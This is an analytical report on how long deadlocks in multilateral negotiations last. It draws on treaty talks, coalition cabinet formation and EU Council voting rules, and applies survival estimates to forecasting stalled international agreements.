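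WTO negotiators missed their 2020 deadline for an agreement on fisheries subsidies. Ministers agreed on a text in June 2022 after dropping most of the rules on overcapacity, which were the hardest part. The text bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. According to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, it was only the second multilateral agreement since the organisation began, and it entered into force on 15 September 2025.

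The 2022 agreement will lapse if members do not agree on the missing rules within four years of its entry into force, unless they decide otherwise. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026) gives the date as 15 September 2029. The prospect of a lapse has not produced a deal so far. The talks paused for about a year after advice in July 2025 to suspend them because a handful of members were holding out. In the autumn of 2026 delegates held brainstorming weeks to prepare for a proper restart in 2027. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, argues that the proposed rules would violate the law of the sea. It is also among the 42 members, about a quarter of the total, that have not ratified the 2022 agreement.

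Cutting the agenda hurts governments that wanted the part that was cut, because others can then get the part they like without conceding anything on the rest. *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026), an opinion column in Governance Now, approvingly describes India as having ratified the 2022 agreement while keeping its full leverage over the remaining issues.

Delegates revived the high seas talks by adding subjects, while ministers revived the trade talks by removing them. *What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) describes both strategies. Negotiators can start with the less controversial parts to build momentum, or wait until the time is ripe for a package deal. The high seas camps wanted different things, so they had something to trade. In the fisheries talks, a single hard subject was blocking easier ones that most members already accepted. Using either strategy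 in the other negotiation would probably have made things worse.

### Shipping emissions, a stall without a veto

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In July 2023 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, set a target of net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It combined a standard for cleaner fuel with a price on emissions above set limits. The proceeds would have gone into a fund to help developing countries.

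Voting rules can stop a single country from blocking an agreement, but they can't stop the majority from shrinking between meetings. Adopting the framework required only two thirds of the votes, and in April it won about 80 percent of those cast. The American government then threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. When members met to adopt it in October 2025, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Opponents couldn't veto the framework, but they needed only a simple majority to postpone it.

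The talks stayed stalled at the next meeting, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The IMO had kept the last day free for a vote but gave it to the regular committee instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Preparatory talks had gone badly, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside the scope of the relevant treaty. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in explanation that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out later, and that changes of government and unexpected conflicts had affected the work (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

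Instead of voting, members agreed on an outline for a replacement. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists what changed:

- The framework had two tiers of emissions targets for each ship. The outline has a single one that splits in two at some later date, and leaves the targets themselves open.
- Companies could comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the money. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
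- Ships would have to start complying in 2030, under rules that take effect in 2029 rather than 2027.

Members will negotiate on a new legal text in April 2027, but it is hard to say whether that counts as movement. Delegates now have a single text and a date. But Tonga warned that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights", and Carbon Brief saw no guarantee that even this version would win enough votes. Island states had originally wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and regarded the 2025 framework as a compromise, and they are now negotiating down from it. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed the delay on a handful of countries and noted that most had backed the core design. The institute favours strong climate rules, but Carbon Brief gives a similar account of who supported the framework.

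If members adopt a weaker framework in 2027, the stall will have lasted about two years, and a forecaster will have to decide whether to count the framework as an agreement or as a weaker result.

### Plastics and pathogens

Governments began negotiating a plastics treaty in 2022 and planned to finish in two years. The planned final session, in Busan, South Korea, ended in December 2024 without an agreed text, and PINA's *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year* (2024) reported that the talks would continue. The next session, in Geneva in August 2025, also ended without agreement.

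Roughly 100 countries want the plastics treaty to limit how much plastic the world makes, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers would confine it largely to managing waste, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. During 2026 the new chair, Julio Cordano, met heads of delegation informally, and Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* described complaints from groups that felt shut out. Cordano then published a guide for negotiators that includes optional wording to exclude production from the treaty. Campaigners said the guide diluted important measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026).

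Cordano, who chairs the plastic treaty talks, thinks a deal is possible at the next session, in Nairobi in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Chairs are rarely pessimistic about their own talks, so this is weak evidence. The optional wording is more informative because it suggests what a deal in Nairobi would probably have to leave out.

Governments missed their May 2024 deadline for the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement and adopted it a year later, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They reached agreement by leaving the hardest subject, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex that they would negotiate afterwards. Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish the annex.

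That annex is now late too, and on 22 May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish it. The African states and the European Union have proposed rival models that differ on who holds the samples and genetic data and when a company's duty to share benefits begins (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Negotiators in Geneva thought they were unlikely to finish early, in 2026. In September they again ended a session without consensus, though delegates described the mood as calm and their positions as converging (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November they reaffirmed the aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). This is the mildest of the nine cases, and a slightly stricter definition of deadlock would exclude it.

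### Six proposed causes

*The politics of deadlocks* appeared in *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations* (2010), edited by the political scientist Amrita Narlikar. Her introduction proposes six causes of deadlock, and each fits at least one of the nine talks.

| Proposed cause | Where it seems to apply |
|---|---|
| A party has a good alternative to an agreement | Pakistan can keep producing fissile material |
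| Parties bluff about how far they will go | Possibly the holdouts on fisheries subsidies |
| Power is spread so that no group can impose a deal | The Doha Round, where India and China could refuse terms set by richer members |
| The institution's rules make blocking easy | The Conference on Disarmament |
| Parties have different ideas of what is fair | The pathogen-sharing annex |
| Politics at home limits what governments can accept | American policy on shipping emissions after the 2024 election |

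The list of causes is useful for describing a deadlock but less useful for predicting how long it will last. Bluffing is almost impossible to observe while it is happening. Several causes also apply to the same talks, so an analyst can usually find one that fits. Most importantly, the causes were present in stalls that ended as well as in those that did not. Eight of the nine forums work by consensus, formally or in practice, including the two where delegates made progress again. The ninth can decide by vote, and it has also stalled.

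How well the holdouts would do without a treaty comes closest to separating the talks that recovered from those that did not. Pakistan and, in 2001, the United States were better off with no treaty than with the one on offer, and those talks never recovered. In the high seas talks, the sceptics had little to lose from a treaty they could decline to join. But this judgement is made with hindsight, and with nine cases the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

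### Counting the endings

By December 2026, one of the nine negotiations, on the high seas, had produced the treaty its supporters wanted. Another, on fisheries subsidies, had produced a weaker result. Governments had abandoned a third, on a biological weapons protocol, and the other six had not ended.

The table below gives the length of each stall, measured from its onset to the first clear movement or abandonment, or to 5 December 2026 if neither had happened by then.

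| Stall | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-sharing annex | 0.5 | Still open |
| Shipping emissions | 1.1 | Still open |
| Biological weapons protocol | 1.3 | Abandoned |
| Plastics | 2.0 | Still open |
| High seas | 5.3 | Moved in June 2011 |
| Fisheries subsidies | 6.6 | Moved in December 2017 |
| Doha Round | 18.4 | Still open |
| Terrorism convention | 24.8 | Still open |
| Fissile material | 30.2 | Still open |

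Six of these figures are only minimum durations, so a simple average would be too low. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which compares each ending only with the stalls that had lasted at least that long. Seven stalls reached 1.3 years and one ended then, so an estimated 6/7, or 86 percent, last longer than that. Five reached 5.3 years and one ended, which leaves 4/5 of the 86 percent, or 69 percent. Four reached 6.6 years and one ended, which leaves 3/4 of the 69 percent, or 51 percent. No longer stall has ended, so the estimate stays at 51 percent for the next 23 years.

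Every stall in this sample that ended did so within seven years. This is a falling hazard, meaning that the longer a stall has lasted, the less likely it is to end in any given year. Bargaining models predict this pattern when costs are hidden or when some disputes were harder from the start, but nine cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A single choice of method can also change the estimate. Treating the Doha Round as abandoned in December 2015, when members stopped agreeing on its mandate, lowers the share still stuck from 51 percent to 34. The stalls are much longer if they end when negotiators agree on a text rather than at the first movement. By that measure, the high seas stall lasted 17 years and the fisheries stall 11. Only the Doha Round produced a binding text within ten years of stalling, the 2013 agreement on customs procedures, which covered one of its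 roughly twenty subjects.

### Why famous deadlocks last longer than most

A list of signed treaties understates how long stalls last, but a list of famous deadlocks overstates it, because long deadlocks have had more time to attract attention and are more likely to be included.

Suppose one negotiation stalls every year. Half of the stalls last one year and the other half last twenty, so the average is 10.5 years. Even a complete list of the stalls under way on a given day will contain about twenty long ones for every short one, because the short ones end sooner. The stalls on that list will last 19 years on average, nearly twice the average for all stalls.

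The bias is probably worse in practice, because people also forget short stalls. The high seas talks were stuck for about six months from August 2022, and the pandemic agreement talks for a year after their first deadline. Few people would list either as a great diplomatic deadlock, and neither is among the nine cases. Adding both as stalls that ended in progress would lower the share still stuck after seven years from 51 percent to about 41 percent.

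A fairer sample would include every negotiation, famous or not, that missed its first official deadline in a given year, with each tracked from the date it missed. The plastics, pathogen and shipping talks come closest, because they are on the list before anyone knows how long they will stay stuck.

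## How long do parties take to form a cabinet, and what delays them?

Parties usually form a cabinet within days or weeks. In Western Europe since 1945, fewer than one government in twenty has taken more than three months to form. Treaty forecasters can still learn from these talks because researchers have dated hundreds of them, including the ones that went badly, and have tested how well their explanations predict new cases.

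In a parliamentary system, a government can stay in office only while a majority of parliament tolerates it. When no party has a majority, party leaders negotiate over who will govern, which ministries each party gets and what the government will do. Meanwhile, caretaker ministers avoid controversial decisions by convention because they no longer have a mandate (Savage 2018, *How and when do presidents influence the duration of coalition bargaining*).

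Belgium went without a full government for 541 days in 2010 and 2011. During that time, its parliament failed to pass a budget, the European Commission rebuked the country, and interest rates on its government bonds rose. Some of the time spent bargaining is useful, though. According to The Loop's *Are parties wasting time negotiating coalition deals*, longer bargaining is associated with longer coalition agreements, and a government that has settled more policies beforehand can spend more of its time in office enacting them.

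### How long formations take

Bromo (2026), in *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments*, measured 917 caretaker periods in 34 democracies between 1945 and 2020. They lasted 60 days on average. Bromo counts each period from when the prime minister resigns, the head of state dissolves parliament or voters go to the polls, whichever happens first. The period ends when a new government takes over, provided that parliament accepts it and could vote it out.

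| How the caretaker period began | Average length |
|---|---|
| Prime minister resigned, no election followed | 15 days |
| Regular election, with no resignation or dissolution first | 54 days |
| Head of state dissolved parliament, then an election | 98 days |
| Prime minister resigned, then dissolution and an election | 153 days |

The last two figures include the election campaign, when the parties have no result to bargain over. The 54 days after a regular election are closer to bargaining time alone. The choice of start date also explains why Bromo gives the Belgian record as 593 days, while most accounts, which count from election day, give 541.

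Bäck, Hellström and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation*, report that forming a government in Western Europe took about a month on average between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, and about two months between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. They count from election day, or from the break-up of the old government if there was no election. Greek, French and British parties normally finish within a week, while Austrian parties need about two months and Belgian and Dutch parties about three.

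A few very long formations pull the average above the typical case. Sutterud's (2015) University of Oslo thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of Theories in Government Formation and Duration*, plots how often each length occurs. The most common length was around ten days, both in the decades before 1990 and among cabinets formed between 1999 and 2015. The median therefore probably lies between ten days and the average. If the most common length hardly changed while the average doubled, most of the increase must have come from the long formations.

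### The longest formations

Most of the longest waits in Western Europe are recent.

| Country | Years | Days from election to new government |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2010–11 | 541 |
| Netherlands | 2021–22 | 299 |
| Belgium | 2024–25 | 239 |
| Netherlands | 2017 | 225 |
| Netherlands | 2023–24 | 223 |
| Netherlands | 1977 | 208 |
| Belgium | 2007 | 194 |
| Germany | 2017–18 | 171 |
| Austria | 2024–25 | 155 |
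| Belgium | 2014 | 139 |
| Sweden | 2018–19 | 134 |

The list leaves out the cabinet negotiations after Belgium's May 2019 election because their end date is debatable. Parties took 494 days to agree on a full coalition, but in March 2020 a minority government won a confidence vote to deal with the pandemic.

The Brussels region has since exceeded the national record for the time taken to form a government. It voted in June 2024 and did not get a new government until February 2026, about twenty months later. Its government needs separate majorities among the French-speaking and Dutch-speaking members of the regional parliament, so either language group could hold up the result.

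### Uncertainty and complexity

Rubinstein's bargaining model and its extensions to legislatures predict that fully informed parties agree at once. *The Duration of Cabinet Formation Processes in Western Multi-Party Democracies* (Diermeier and van Roozendaal, 1998) argues that real parties take longer because they don't know what the others would accept and need the first rounds of talks to find out. It tests this on 304 cabinet formations in 13 democracies between 1945 and 1989.

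Nobody can measure uncertainty directly, so they used two signs of it, which were whether the talks followed an election, which brings in new members and party platforms, and whether parliament had just defeated the previous government. When Sutterud repeated the analysis, an election added about 25 days to the talks, with a plausible range of 13 to 42. A previous defeat also seemed to add time, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

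Martin and Vanberg (2003), in *Wasting Time?*, argued that talks take longer when more parties are involved and when their programmes are further apart. Scholars usually call this explanation complexity, though Bäck and colleagues note that Martin and Vanberg thought the same measures could stand for uncertainty, since two like-minded parties have less to find out about each other than six that disagree. For forecasting, whether the measures predict delay matters more than the label.

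*Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process* (Golder, 2010) combined the two explanations using 383 formations in 16 West European countries between 1944 and 1998. Uncertainty always caused delay, but the number of parties and the ideological spread between them did so only when there was enough uncertainty. Parties that already know what the others want can immediately discard hopeless combinations, however many there are.

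Researchers usually count parties by their effective number, which gives small parties less weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. Three parties with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the seats count as 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 effective parties.

Bromo's larger dataset broadly supports Golder's result. After a regular election, each additional effective party lengthened the caretaker period by about 22 percent. When a prime minister resigned and no election followed, the increase was only about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. At those rates, going from three effective parties to six would make the wait about 80 percent longer after an election and about 3 percent longer without one. The pattern was weaker when the head of state had dissolved parliament first.

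Bäck and colleagues found that cabinet talks lasted about eight days longer for every additional 10 percent of seats held by radical left or right parties. Other parties often refuse to govern with radicals, so they have to settle larger disagreements among themselves to form a majority.

Anything that reduces the number of governments worth proposing should shorten the talks. Savage found that, among 26 European democracies, those with powerful elected presidents form cabinets faster, because parties don't propose governments that the president would block or undermine. Extra hurdles sometimes lengthen the talks. In Bromo's data, caretaker periods were about 47 percent longer where the cabinet had to win a vote of confidence after the head of state appointed it, but a vote to choose the prime minister beforehand made no clear difference. *Uncertainty, Complexity and Bicameralism* (Giannetti,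 Pedrazzani and Pinto, 2024) found, across about 700 formations in 28 countries, that uncertainty and complexity delay talks more where parliament has two chambers.

### Attempts that fail

One formation can contain several failed attempts. After Spain's election in July 2023, the conservative leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo lost two votes in parliament in September, and the Socialist Pedro Sánchez won one in November. Most datasets record this as a single formation.

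*Coalition Bargaining Duration in Multiparty Democracies* (Ecker and Meyer 2017) instead records each bargaining attempt separately. It covers 303 attempts in 19 European democracies, about 30 percent of which failed. Statisticians call a deal and a breakdown competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the other. Each has its own hazard, the rate at which ongoing attempts end that way.

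Suppose parties trying to form a cabinet reach a deal at a rate of 0.14 a week and break off talks at a rate of 0.06 a week. These rates are invented, but they reproduce a 30 percent failure rate, because 0.06 is 30 percent of the combined rate of 0.20. The average attempt lasts 1/0.20, or five weeks. After five weeks, about 44 percent of attempts have succeeded, 19 percent have failed and 37 percent are still going.

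At most 70 percent of attempts to form a cabinet succeed, because the breakdowns are final and would not have become deals if observed for longer. An analyst who treated them as unfinished cases would use only the rate of 0.14, and would wrongly conclude that half of all attempts succeed within five weeks and that every attempt succeeds in the end. The error would be larger for trade talks, where Konken found a failure rate of 46 percent.

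Fast talks aren't necessarily successful. If something doubles both the rate at which attempts succeed and the rate at which they fail, the average attempt takes half as long, but 30 percent still fail.

Ecker and Meyer expected attempts to form a coalition to be quicker when the parties had similar ideologies, had governed together before, had long-serving leaders, or cared about different issues. They found that features of the negotiating parties matter, in addition to elections and the number of parties in parliament. Because parties choose whom to negotiate with, the attempts on record are not a random sample of all possible coalitions. Ecker and Meyer corrected for this with a copula, a function that links two quantities that may be related.

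When an attempt fails, the parties usually try again, but the outcomes of successive attempts are not independent. In 2021 Bulgarian parties failed six times in a row and voters went to the polls three times before a government took office, 254 days after the process began. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, six straight failures would happen less than once in a thousand formations. A parliament that has failed to agree on one government is probably more likely than others to fail on the next.

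Bulgaria's constitution obliged the president to dissolve parliament after a set number of failed attempts to form a government. Bromo found that countries with such a rule had caretaker periods about 28 percent longer than those without one, although the threat of dissolution might be expected to speed up talks. Part of the difference is the weeks needed to hold another election, and part may be the new uncertainty that an election brings. A new election may not change much. Spanish parties negotiated for more than four months after the election of December 2015, and a second election then produced a similar parliament. It took another four months before the Socialists gave way and let a conservative minority govern, much as one side eventually does in a war of attrition.

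### How well the models predict

All these studies explain formations that had already happened, but a forecaster needs models that can predict new ones. Sutterud tested two of the models by fitting each to its original cases, then comparing its predictions for later cabinets with what happened. Sutterud measured the typical error as the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

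| Model | Error on the original cases | Error on randomly held-out cases | Error on later cabinets, up to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diermeier and van Roozendaal | 32.5 days | 33.5 days | 36.5 days |
| Golder | 23.5 days | 25.5 days | 38 days |

Both errors are large, given that cabinets most often take about ten days to form. Golder's richer model fitted the original cases much better than the simpler one, but did no better on later cabinets. The comparison is rough because Sutterud tested the models on different sets of later cabinets, 96 for the simpler model and 70 for Golder's.

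The middle column of the table shows the results of a test in which Sutterud mixed old and new cabinets, set aside a random fifth of them, predicted those from the rest, and repeated the process for each fifth. Golder's model lost almost no accuracy on this test, which suggests that it was not merely fitted to noise. It did worse when it had to predict later cabinets from earlier ones. Forecasters always have to predict the future from the past, so random testing alone would have made the model look more reliable for forecasting than it is.

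Even these results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The longest formation in Sutterud's data lasted 272 days, so the data don't include the full length of the record Belgian formation. If Golder's model had predicted 60 days for that formation, adding it to the 70 later cabinets would raise the model's typical error from 38 days to about 68.

Every model here predicts long formations poorly. The Diermeier and van Roozendaal model predicted no more than about 70 days for any of its original cases. Bäck and colleagues fitted a newer model to 17 countries from 1945 to 2019, and it also grossly underestimated the length of the most drawn-out formations. For Sweden in 2018 it predicted 48 days, its highest prediction for any Swedish election since 1976, but the parties took 134.

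Ecker and Meyer (2015), in *The duration of government formation processes in Europe*, found few clear effects, and their models worked better in Western Europe than in the newer democracies of the East, as Savage reports. One response to such weak results has been to use simpler models. In 2012, Golder, Golder and Siegel proposed a model in which parties act almost at random, subject only to the rules that some government is always in office and that a new one needs majority support. They argued that it predicted formations better than more elaborate models. Martin and Vanberg criticized this approach in 2014 in *A Step in the Wrong Direction*.

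### Why Sweden took 134 days

Bäck and colleagues interviewed 37 people close to the Swedish talks, including the party leaders and the speaker of parliament, to explain the 86 days that their model missed. Sweden's previous longest cabinet formation took 40 days, after the 1920 election.

The first delay came from an alliance of four Swedish centre-right parties, which had formed in 2004, governed together for eight years and campaigned on joint platforms. In September 2018 they fell short of a majority and could govern only with votes from the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party. Two of the four, the Centre Party and the Liberals, had promised voters not to depend on those votes, so they had to break either with their allies or with their promise. They argued about it internally for almost three months before opening proper talks with the Social Democrats on 4 December.

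Across the 17 countries, Bäck and colleagues found no clear effect of alliances announced before an election on the length of cabinet talks. Such alliances are supposed to speed up talks, since the partners have already done some of their bargaining. The Swedish case suggests they may not do so overall because, although a winning alliance has a government ready, a losing one has to break up before a cabinet can form.

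Mistrust caused the second delay. The Centre Party announced its demands to the press before the talks and publicly dismissed the Social Democrats' private reply as a humiliatingly low bid. The Social Democrats concluded that the Centre Party only wanted to look as if it was trying to reach a deal. When the Centre Party's leader then warned that the emerging deal would not be acceptable, the Social Democrats thought she was bluffing. Her party rejected the deal on 9 December.

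The same four parties tried again in January and agreed in about five days. Officials had settled some of the hardest issues between the two parties before Christmas, so each side knew what the other really wanted. The policies in the January deal were nearly the same as in December, and the main change was a timetable with a date for each reform. The Centre Party and the Liberals had good reason to ask for dates, because they would be supporting the government from outside the cabinet and would have no ministers to push the reforms through.

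Bäck and colleagues' explanation fits the interviews, but they chose Sweden because their model had failed there, and an explanation built for a single surprising case is hard to test. Their statistical evidence on familiarity, meaning how much parties have governed together, is weaker. Going from no familiarity to the maximum shortened formations by about 14 days, but this result did not hold under other reasonable measures of familiarity.

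### What carries over to treaty talks

The longest national cabinet formation on record was short compared with deadlocks in treaty talks. Of the nine deadlocked treaty talks examined earlier, the two that started moving again had been stuck for more than five years. Even successful trade negotiations take 28 months on average, about fourteen times as long as the average caretaker period.

More importantly, cabinet talks always end, though sometimes only after another election. The survival curve for cabinets therefore falls to zero, and cabinet data can't be used to estimate what share of deadlocks last indefinitely. Judging by the nine cases, that share could be around half for treaties, so a forecaster who applied the cabinet curve to the AI talks would leave out indefinite deadlock, which is the most likely disappointing outcome.

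The effect of extra parties doesn't transfer well either. Each additional party in parliament gives the others more partners to consider. Three equal parties can form four different majority coalitions, counting the one that includes everybody, and seven can form 64. Under a consensus rule, only one coalition is possible, however many states attend. Extra states can still slow the talks by adding possible objectors, but the coefficients from cabinet studies do not measure that.

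Cabinet talks count against the idea that dropping a consensus rule brings quick agreement. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, parties agree immediately as soon as the rules let them leave out even one member. Parliaments decide by majority, yet parties still take weeks to form a cabinet. The most likely reasons are that real parties are unsure what the others want, which the model leaves out, and that each partner can veto the terms once a coalition has taken shape. Replacing consensus with a vote in Geneva would remove the Russian and American vetoes, but the cabinet record gives little reason to expect a quick text afterwards.

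The findings about information seem to apply better to treaty talks. Cabinet talks are slowest after an election, when parties have to relearn what the others will accept. Treaty talks have no common election, but any government can change, and its delegation's instructions can change a lot with it, as the American reversal on shipping emissions after 2024 shows. Coalition partners who care about different issues also have something to trade, as the two camps in the high seas talks did when they combined their priorities in one package. A dated timetable like Sweden's could help when one side fears that the other will take its part of a bargain and not deliver the rest.

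The benefit of familiarity probably carries over only partly to AI negotiations. Negotiators who know each other spend less time working out which warnings are bluffs, and the Swedish parties lacked that familiarity in December. But delegates in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and know fairly well what Russia and the United States want, so more years of acquaintance are unlikely to reveal a deal that nobody has noticed.

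## How long do legislative deadlocks last, and do extra vetoes lengthen them?

Treaty records can't show how much delay a veto causes, because every signatory has to consent. Legislatures allow a better test, since the European Union has passed thousands of laws under written voting rules, some requiring every government's consent and others only a large majority. Most researchers find that unanimity is slower, but their estimates range from 15 percent slower to almost five times as long. One study compared laws on the same subjects before and after a rule change and couldn't isolate the effect.

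### Veto player theory

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that a policy can change only if every veto player prefers the new version to the existing one. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the range of possible changes but never widen it. Hertz and Leuffen (2009), in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, summarise the prediction as greater "policy stability", meaning that the existing policy becomes harder to replace. But a newcomer whose preferences lie between those of the existing veto players will not reject anything they would all have accepted, so one extreme newcomer can do more to block change than many moderate ones.

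*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König 2000) illustrates this with seven governments on a line. Government 1 might want the least regulation and government 7 the most, and each prefers policies closer to its own position. Under unanimity, any existing policy between 1 and 7 is stuck, because any move would make at least one government worse off. If five votes out of seven are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 are stuck. If the existing policy is at 2, for example, governments 3 to 7 would all vote for slightly more regulation.

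In this model, a policy changes at once or never, so the model alone cannot predict delay. Schulz and König also assume that governments can get out of a deadlock by trading concessions on other subjects, and that this takes longer when the range of policies that are stuck is wider. Häge, in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, objects that governments with full information could agree on such trades immediately. The delay more plausibly comes from having to find out what each government would accept, which takes longer when more governments have to agree.

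### Unanimity and majority voting in the European Union

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and ministers from the member governments decide on them in the Council. The treaty article a proposal is based on determines whether the Council needs unanimity or a qualified majority. In the 1980s and 1990s, a qualified majority was about five sevenths of the weighted votes. The European Parliament originally only gave advice on laws, but treaty reforms in 1987 and 1993 strengthened its role.

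Schulz and König tracked 5,183 proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994, measuring the time from the European Commission's proposal to the Council's decision. The median was 156 days, but one proposal, on tax exemptions, took almost ten years. More than a quarter were still undecided at the end of 1995, and the analysis included these as unfinished cases. After controlling for the subject, the type of law and the year, Schulz and König estimated that proposals requiring unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those that a majority could pass, and that giving the Parliament a formal role made proposals take 3.9 times as long.

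The voting rule mattered mainly in the first 300 days, when proposals under majority voting had a much higher hazard than those requiring unanimity. Among proposals pending longer than that, the hazard was about the same under both rules. Schulz and König therefore rejected the Cox model that Moser and Rose later used for trade deals, because it assumes that a feature such as the voting rule multiplies the hazard by the same factor however long a case has been pending.

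A new proposal is much more likely to pass quickly under majority voting, but the voting rule is little help in predicting when a proposal that has already been stuck for a year will move. The second finding matters more for forecasting. However, it comes from the raw data, and old proposals are probably stuck for different reasons under the two rules. A proposal that fails for years under majority voting must have many opponents, while one that needs unanimity may have only one.

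*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) covers only directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law and tend to be more important than other EU acts. Its main analysis includes 1,141 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. Until 1979, directives under unanimity took about 3.9 times as long as those under majority voting. After 1979, they took only about 15 percent longer.

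Golub attributes the change to the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, who took office in 1979 and threatened to obstruct decisions until Britain got money back from the European budget. But the variable for this effect marks every proposal made from 1979 onwards, so it also captures anything else that changed that year. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, criticises Golub for speculating about such effects without measuring what the governments wanted.

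The two studies overlap from 1984, but their estimates for that period differ greatly, most likely because they cover different laws. Schulz and König included regulations and decisions, many of them routine, and more than two thirds of their proposals concerned agriculture and trade. Golub left out regulations and decisions to concentrate on contentious laws. König replies that ministers personally discussed far more regulations than directives, which suggests that many regulations were contentious too.

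Golub's 1,141 directives also leave out 121 proposals that the Commission withdrew, about a tenth of all the directives it proposed in the period. If most of the withdrawn proposals required unanimity, leaving them out would understate how much vetoes lengthen deadlocks.

Governments can also reach agreement much faster without a change of rules. The median time to adopt a directive fell from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978, while the voting rules and membership stayed the same.

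### A before-and-after test

The Lisbon Treaty should allow a cleaner test, because from 1 December 2009 it moved several subjects from unanimity to majority voting and left the rules for others unchanged. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, compared the time from proposal to the Council's first decision for 1,038 proposals from 2005 to 2011. Where the voting rule changed, the median went from 580 days under unanimity to 596 days under majority voting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

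This doesn't show that vetoes are harmless, because for most of these subjects the treaty also gave the Parliament an equal say with the Council. Across all subjects where the Parliament gained that power, the median duration rose from 251 days to 581. In agriculture and fisheries, where majority voting already applied and only the Parliament's role changed, it rose from 223 days to more than 544. Losing the national vetoes may have shortened the process by about as much as the Parliament's new veto lengthened it.

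Only ten proposals could separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the Parliament's role, because only the voting rule changed for them. They moved faster under majority voting, but ten proposals are too few to rely on. Häge also ran an ordinary Cox regression on the full sample, which showed a large benefit from majority voting. A regression can produce such an estimate even when the data contain almost no cases that could test it, and Häge suspects that the earlier studies have the same problem.

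The clearest result is that giving the Parliament a veto more than doubled the time. This supports the theory that extra vetoes lengthen deadlocks, though the delay may come partly from the publicity a parliament brings and not only from its power to refuse.

### Does a vote speed things up if nobody calls one?

In the Council, ministers often reach agreement without voting. In the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, France insisted that talks on matters of very important national interest continue until everyone agreed, and many scholars believe this gave each government an informal veto for nearly two decades. But in Golub's data, majority voting had its largest measured advantage during the 1970s, when it was supposedly out of use.

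Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, examined the effect of a 1974 summit in Paris where leaders said they would stop requiring unanimity on everything. The announcement had no measurable effect, and Golub and Ovádek conclude that the formal voting rules had already been working. A government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise before anyone calls a vote.

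This benefit is less clear in treaty talks where voting is allowed but rare. The UN General Assembly could adopt the convention on terrorism by vote, but the talks have been stuck since 2002. Delegates there may not believe that anyone will call a vote, whereas EU ministers know from experience that it can happen.

### Do more member states slow the Council down?

The EU's enlargements are close to a test of how adding parties affects delay, and under unanimity each new member also adds a veto. Golub found in 1999 that the entry of Greece in 1981 and of Spain and Portugal in 1986 made no measurable difference to how long legislation took, whether or not it required unanimity.

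Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that four earlier studies of decision speed had serious flaws in their methods. Golub used a larger set of directives and a different model, and found that enlargement had sped up decision-making. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, found that enlargement had slowed it down when they included regulations and decisions as well as directives and extended the period to 2006, two years after ten countries joined.

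| Study | Laws covered | Time under unanimity, compared with majority voting | Effect of more members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and König | 5,183 binding proposals, 1984–94 | 4.8 times as long | Not tested |
| Golub, 1999 | 1,141 directives, 1974–95 | 3.9 times as long until 1979, then 1.15 times | None |
| Golub, 2007 | 1,669 directives, from 1968 | Longer | Faster |
| Hertz and Leuffen | Directives, regulations and decisions, 1976–2006 | Not their question | Slower |
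| Häge | 1,038 legislative proposals, 2005–11 | No clear difference | Not tested |

Häge also simulated talks among 6 to 30 governments under a 72 percent majority rule. Each simulated government joined nearby groups until its own group was large enough to block a decision. Talks lengthened almost in proportion to the number of governments, because a larger council needs a larger blocking group. They also lengthened when governments were more patient, but the distance between the governments' preferred outcomes hardly mattered. The simulation does not cover unanimity, where every government can block alone, and it assumes that some deal would benefit everyone.

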